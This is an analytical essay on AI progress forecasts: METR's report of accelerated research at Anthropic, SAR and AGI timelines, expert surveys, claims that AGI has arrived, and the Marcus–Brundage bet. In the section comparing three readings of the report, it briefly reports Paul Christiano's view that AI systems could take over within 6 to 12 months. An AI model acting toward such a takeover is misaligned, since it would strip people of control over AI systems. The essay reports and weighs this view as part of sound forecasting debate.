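The acceleration surprised the forecasters. In August, their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November, even with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. At the time, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

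They call their explanation of the miss highly preliminary and draw no strong conclusions from it. They considered different settings and changes to the model itself, and one of the main causes they suspect is how the model treats AI that falls just short of automating all coding. That seems plausible given the model's history. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced the model, predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than before, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. If METR is right, AI is already providing much of that help.

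For the filtered forecast in the last row of the table, the group kept the existing model and threw away the simulations that didn't match METR's findings. Such an acceleration had a less than 4% chance in the model, so fewer than 400 out of 10,000 simulations would remain. Half of those reach SAR by February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 makes the dates later, because the simulations that fit both figures tend to accelerate more slowly.

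This method treats the 1.7 as known, although METR was very unsure of the number behind it. Suppose METR's findings were ten times as likely if the true figure was at least 1.7 as if it was lower. Someone who trusted the August model would start with odds of 4 to 96 that the figure was at least 1.7, end up with 40 to 96, or about 29%, and conclude that it was probably lower. The forecasters evidently trust METR's report, along with their other evidence, more than their August model. That is reasonable after such a miss, but the February 2027 date comes from the same model, so it doesn't deserve much trust either.

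### Would researchers have to be ten times faster?

A 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out how much more. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, the total was two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, methods have to contribute three. Allowing for other starting shares and for uncertainty about AI's part, Cotra says methods must improve two to three times as fast.
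2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't grow any faster, progress on methods rises with the square root of the work. Doubling or tripling it takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. After several months of faster progress, the necessary speed-up might be around tenfold.

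She means that it is as if everyone at Anthropic had ten working days for every day that passes outside. This is different from each researcher having the output of a team of ten, since ten people get in one another's way.

Cotra notes that this fits the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls surprisingly well. But the polls are weak evidence, and other estimates from earlier in the year were much lower. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, assuming that the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree with him. By the first two steps of Cotra's calculation, doubling the work done would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*,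 published on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were even as useful as making its staff work four times as fast.

By Cotra's reasoning, anyone who can't believe that Anthropic's researchers work ten times as fast also has a reason to doubt that AI caused most of the doubling. The estimates from earlier in the year don't settle the question, because the models have improved since and Kwa's figure is only a lower bound. But if Cotra is right, the speed-up must have grown greatly within a few months.

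The cause matters for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold that is met when overall progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

### Where test scores stand in for research

The forecasts use benchmark progress as a substitute for general research ability in three places, the first of which is Epoch's index. Lewis objects that the index's points may not represent equal gains. This matters because the claim that progress has doubled compares two stretches of the scale. A mildly uneven scale could account for part of the 1.9-fold difference, but it would have to be very uneven to account for all of it.

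The second is the step from well-specified tasks to the rest of research. AP reported METR's warning that the acceleration might hold only for tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not for "messy" ones. Progress on the two kinds of task can differ greatly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have an even chance of completing some easily checked programming tasks that would take a person years or decades. Its author put the chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%.

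The third is research taste. In the filtered forecast's typical simulation, AI matches a median researcher's taste by September 2026. In METR's November tests, the models failed to design useful evaluations. This is some evidence against the forecast, since taste should help with choosing what is worth measuring.

Naam makes a broader version of this objection, based on the task records from OpenAI and Google. He also calls it irresponsible of Anthropic to say that AI may soon double its pace of progress while withholding the best evidence for this.

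Still, a good deal of AI research can be checked automatically. For example, a program can measure whether a change to the training method makes a model learn faster. AI could therefore speed up research a lot while people choose the experiments. This makes METR's estimate easier to believe than the date for SAR, because a SAR would also have to choose the experiments.

### Catching up and spending more

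Naam also points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Suppose the best model in the industry gains 15 points every year. Anthropic's models gain 12 points a year for two years and fall 6 points behind, then catch up in the third year by gaining 21. Anthropic's models improved 1.75 times as fast in the third year as before, but the best model in the industry still gained only 15 points. METR itself says it may have overestimated the acceleration, and lists unusually slow early growth at Anthropic as one possible reason.

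A company can't keep catching up once it is in front. If catching up explains most of the 1.9, Anthropic's pace should fall back towards that of the whole industry, and extending the recent line to 2027 would be a mistake. Comparing the internal models of several companies would help settle this, but only Anthropic has let METR study its research in this way.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much of it came from AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. If they also spend more on running their own models as research assistants, higher spending and the use of AI are partly the same explanation.

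It still matters which explanation is right. If Anthropic sped up because it spent more, speeding up further would require spending to grow even faster, which can't continue for long. If better models sped up the research, that research produces better models in turn, and the acceleration could sustain itself.

### What could hold it back

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it changed its mind several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in this finding. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge it.

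*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raised the general worry in response to the original scenario. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, is that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. Suppose AI does 80% of research work ten times as fast and can't help with the other 20%, such as waiting for a long experiment to finish. The whole job then takes 28% of the original time, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, research would go only five times as fast.

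Cotra's calculation has no such ceiling. She assumes that progress grows with the square root of the work done, so a hundred times as much work gives ten times the progress from the same computers, because researchers can use the extra time to plan better experiments. This is plausible for modest speed-ups, but becomes less plausible for larger ones if many experiments take weeks however well people plan them. The two assumptions give similar results for small speed-ups and very different ones for large speed-ups, so we can't use a year of data from Anthropic to determine which will hold when AI does nearly all of the work.

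### Three readings of the same report

Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the past couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, goes further. thezvi reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. A takeover requires more than fast research, so his forecast also depends on assumptions about what AI systems would try to do and whether people could stop them.

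Mowshowitz also expects AI to advance much faster in 2027 than in earlier years, but he puts the chance of a SAR that year at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario. He was surprised that the report changed so many minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing much the same thing for months. Other forecasters could fairly reply that they had reason to wait for an outside review, although METR had to rely on the company's data and couldn't publish most of what persuaded it.

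His estimate seems easier to defend than the AI Futures Project's. The evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on checkable tasks is fairly strong, but a SAR in 2027 also requires that AI caused most of the acceleration, that the faster pace lasts, and that research taste keeps up with test scores. Even if each of these had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three holding would be only about 50%.

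If the leading companies still depend on human researchers at the end of February 2027, that will count only slightly against the filtered forecast, because half of its simulations reach SAR later. The same observation at the end of 2027 would count against it much more. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. If developers slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive has urged, a missed date will be much weaker evidence that the forecasters were wrong.

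## Forecasts by expert panels and named researchers

The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research in 2027. Large panels of experts expect AGI decades later, but two of Google DeepMind's founders expect it before 2030. The table lists the main forecasts from oldest to newest because opinions have changed quickly.

| Forecaster | Date stated | What counts as AGI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
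| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047, if nothing disrupts science |
| The same researchers | 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | 2025 | Lists of abilities, some including robotics | About five years away |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | – | About ten years away |
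| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at up to five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| The same panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As above | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Gary Marcus | Spring 2026 | Every human cognitive ability | Not this decade |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Possibly the same as Marcus | 2028 or 2029 |
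| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Probably the cognitive tasks most people can do | 65% before 2028 |

Sarma and colleagues report the figures for the AI Impacts survey and Metaculus. Legg's 65% comes from Inc. Russia, which reports that he raised it from 50% amid a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics. The earlier 50% was for "minimal AGI", which Legg defines as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). He expected "full AGI", which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. Inc. Russia mentions only AGI, but the 65% is probably also for minimal AGI, since it updates the earlier figure.

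Hassabis's forecast has moved further. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and by May he suggested about 2030, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In October he said two to three years. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes his January definition of AGI, which required a system that could come up with something like general relativity, invent a new genre of art and match people's physical skills. It is unclear whether his October forecast assumes all of these abilities.

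Two other prominent sceptics hold views that don't imply a particular year for AGI, so they are harder to place in a table of dates. Yann LeCun mainly claims that language models are the wrong route, and François Chollet considers rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 to be real progress towards AGI.

### What the panel's 2050 means

The experts' median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which they consider 80% likely. They therefore give it about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. To reach 50% overall, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall median is about halfway between those years, in 2057 or 2058. (This treats the median answers to several questions as if one person had given them all.)

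The panel also forecast AGI only indirectly, by predicting when more than half of the panelists would agree that it exists. If a system met the definition in 2040 and the panelists argued about it for three years, the correct answer would be 2043. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes the panel for a question of this kind. One argument for such questions is that people sometimes answer more honestly when asked about others. They also provide a way to determine whether the forecast was right, which is useful for a term as disputed as AGI.

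### Definitions or expected progress?

The two AI Impacts medians are 69 years apart, which shows how much the definition can matter. Sarma and colleagues note that even with one definition, how a question is framed can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

The choice of definition matters much less for Legg's forecast, because he expects only three to six years between minimal and full AGI. Forecasters who expect slower progress may put decades between the same two thresholds. How much of the disagreement definitions explain therefore depends on how fast forecasters expect AI to progress.

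On Legg's estimate, if minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. The panel's conditional median is 2050, even though its definition is in some ways less demanding than full AGI. It doesn't require new scientific theories, although it does add a limit on cost. On Legg's view of progress, the difference in definitions accounts for roughly three to six of the 22 years between 2028 and 2050. The other 16 to 19 come mostly from different expectations of how fast AI will improve.

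Marcus and Hassabis also show that differing definitions don't fully explain differing forecasts. Marcus says he shares the definition Hassabis gave in January, when their dates were also compatible. Their forecasts have since diverged. If Hassabis still uses that definition, they disagree only about progress. If he has dropped the requirement for physical skills without saying so, some of his apparent change of mind is a change of definition.

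Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, studied disagreement among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who all answered the same questions. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A shared definition would therefore leave plenty of disagreement. The panel's AGI forecasts are also several months older than Legg's and predate both the release of GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's mathematical results.

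### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, and Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose judgement to trust. But in October, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own as a panel member, with what had happened. The table shows the main results. LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of competitive programming problems.

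| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Just over 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
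| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, superforecasters and the public most, but that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

Progress had sped up in 2024, and he attributes his early mistakes partly to not knowing whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something between the old pace and the new one. The panel seems to have made a similar mistake in its time-horizon forecasts. When the survey opened in April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, half the 2025 rate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published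 a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The same experts' median forecast was that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings beyond Mythos Preview, which would take about five months at the rate of 3.6 months per doubling that METR found in November.

The missed forecasts are less independent than they look in a table. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a forecaster who got FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon wrong may have made only one error, about the general pace of progress.

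Other forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were also about right on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Their largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. Epoch AI called their prediction of 60% for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, fairly close, but it later corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error.

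These forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd, who was more optimistic than most of his panel, expected 32% a year later. "Almost everyone" is therefore too strong. The forecasts depended heavily on who was asked, and probably also on how far ahead they had to look.

Some forecasts also overestimated progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which it rates mostly false. It also lists a software developer's prediction of AGI by the end of that year, based on skill at proving theorems. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but none did.

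### The mathematics forecasts

McLau's forecast looks better when compared with others on the same subject. AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The researchers' median date for AI solving a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the same month the results came out.

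The researchers expected the wait to last 29 years from December 2024. If the proof is correct, it lasted less than two, so they were wrong by a factor of about 17. The date could still be considered open if the solution must be unaided and formally accepted by mathematicians, but the many other open problems solved in October make 2054 hard to defend.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were closer. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann proof seems to meet the weaker condition of substantial help. If the chance was the same each year until it happened, the forecast implies only about an 8% chance by November 2026. Todd's estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. This one result doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated, but their other mathematical forecast, on FrontierMath,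 was also much too low, which is stronger evidence.

### Did they also underestimate the effects?

Todd, like most of the people whose forecasts he compares, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and none have appeared so far. People who underestimated the models therefore did not generally underestimate their effect on the economy.

The forecasts of use and revenue fall in between. People used AI for more of their work than expected, and revenue grew faster. But even $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of American GDP, so AI companies can beat every revenue forecast without a visible change in total output. (Todd's own median of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.)

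This record favours the sceptics less than it might seem to, because Todd, who expected fast progress, also predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. A forecast that both sides made can't show which side understands the economy better. A comparison will be more useful when their predictions differ, perhaps around 2030.

The panel's forecasts of AI's long-term effects have changed only slightly. Panelists rate AI on a ten-level scale of technological importance, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts' average forecast for AI's level by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts gave a 35% chance of level 9 or above. But their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so they apparently think AI could matter as much as agriculture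 without meeting their definition of AGI.

Financial markets offer another forecast, by people with money at stake. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' argument that if explosive growth were coming, it should show up in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. A standard formula is

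real interest rate = *ρ* + *γ* × *g*

where *ρ* is how much people prefer income now to income later, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra income loses its value to them as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Markets have shown no sign of anything like that. Investors could be as wrong as the survey respondents were about mathematics, or they could expect AGI without explosive growth.

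### September's claims that AGI had arrived

Some people think AGI has already arrived. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on this period, and perhaps this model, as the time when AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived."

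In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang when an AI system could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Jacobs (2026) reports in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Huang said it was possible now, but added that Fridman hadn't said the company had to last. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. On AGI, OpenAI's Greg Brockman soon afterwards described himself as "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Semafor reported in the spring that the physicist who invented the term also thought AGI had already arrived.

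Neither Huang nor Brockman defined AGI in September. When reporters pressed Brockman, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought Astra qualified (Goldstuck, *AI is now superior to humans*). OpenAI did not claim this in its launch materials. Marcus accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Huang also has an obvious commercial interest, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and 400,000 more are coming, as Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

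OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares this definition with Astra's results. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a harder test of operating a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers longer workflows. These scores can't show whether Astra outperforms people unless people take the same tests. But in October, OpenAI's agents were completing less than half of the two- to four-hour tasks its researchers gave them, so OpenAI had almost certainly not met its definition.

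Under Legg's weaker definition, Astra counts as minimal AGI if it can do what most people can. He proposed giving human testers full access to the system and months to search for weak points, and calling it minimal AGI only if they find none. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thinks they would find plenty. He told Information Age, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, that he was confident there were trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Walsh gave no examples there, but Zvi Mowshowitz describes a possible one in a later model. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

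The market research company Forrester disagrees and argues that critics keep making the definition of AGI harder to meet. This is partly true, since a system like Astra would have met many people's idea of AGI ten years ago. But the remedy would be to choose a definition and test systems against it, which Huang and Brockman didn't do.

### Astra against the proposed tests

In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), the AGI Society, which is linked to the field's annual conference, compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It starts from the position that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

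The tests involve very different tasks. In Alan Turing's Imitation Game, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. To pass the Lovelace Test, it must create something its designers can't explain. In the Coffee Test, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and in the Employment Test, a system has to do the jobs people are paid to do.

The Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test. It had results for Astra itself on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, and these were very strong. Other proposed abilities had not been directly tested on Astra. The comparison is therefore not enough to confirm or confidently deny that AGI has arrived, although a model with no body clearly cannot pass the robot tests.

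The Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. An unnamed OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only formalized and checked it. A company doesn't yet have a general system if one of its systems proves theorems and another writes good legal documents.

### Ten tasks and a bet

One of the tests on the Society's list is a bet. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. In shortened form, they are:

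1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarize it accurately without spoilers.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters, including what it leaves unsaid.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
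5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or from talking to a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
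10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can check.

The tasks can't be divided among ten separate systems, although some tailoring is allowed. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work. They may count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system that does it. Both men agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

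The judges have not ruled, so AI has officially completed none of the tasks. In a comment on Astra reproduced in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said that, as far as he knew, no AI had completed any of them. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he had written that he would be surprised if Astra managed even five.

Marcus has a stake in the answer, and two of the tasks seem closer to being achieved than he acknowledges. Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, which is good evidence for task 4, but that task covers almost any video game, whereas nothing moves between turns in ARC-AGI-3. Marcus and Brundage later specified that task 10 requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Astra formalized the Navier–Stokes proof, but formalizing one long proof doesn't show that a system could do the same for any 20 papers it was given.

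Task 9 is harder to judge. The Riemann proof is arguably of Nobel calibre, but Levent Alpöge chose its direction. Inc. Russia describes two physics results from the autumn in which researchers worked with Astra, one on quantum gravity and one on simulating the Standard Model of particle physics. People led both, and physicists are still discussing the quantum gravity result. For task 5, the best evidence in Live Science is praise from an executive at a legal software company, included in OpenAI's own announcement, rather than a test result.

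The pass mark is also higher than it looks, because an AI system can fail only two tasks and so must succeed on at least one of the three that require Pulitzer-, Oscar- or Nobel-calibre work. Probably no living person could do eight of the ten. Forrester objects that several of the tasks are closer to tests of superintelligence, and this seems right. Success on eight would be strong evidence of AGI, as the two men agreed, but failure would not be strong evidence against it.

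Brundage accepted poor odds in his bet with Marcus. He pays $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus pays $2,000 if Brundage wins, so Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave him a 17% chance. Forecasters on the site were much more optimistic about individual tasks with a later deadline. They gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would be able to convert proofs.
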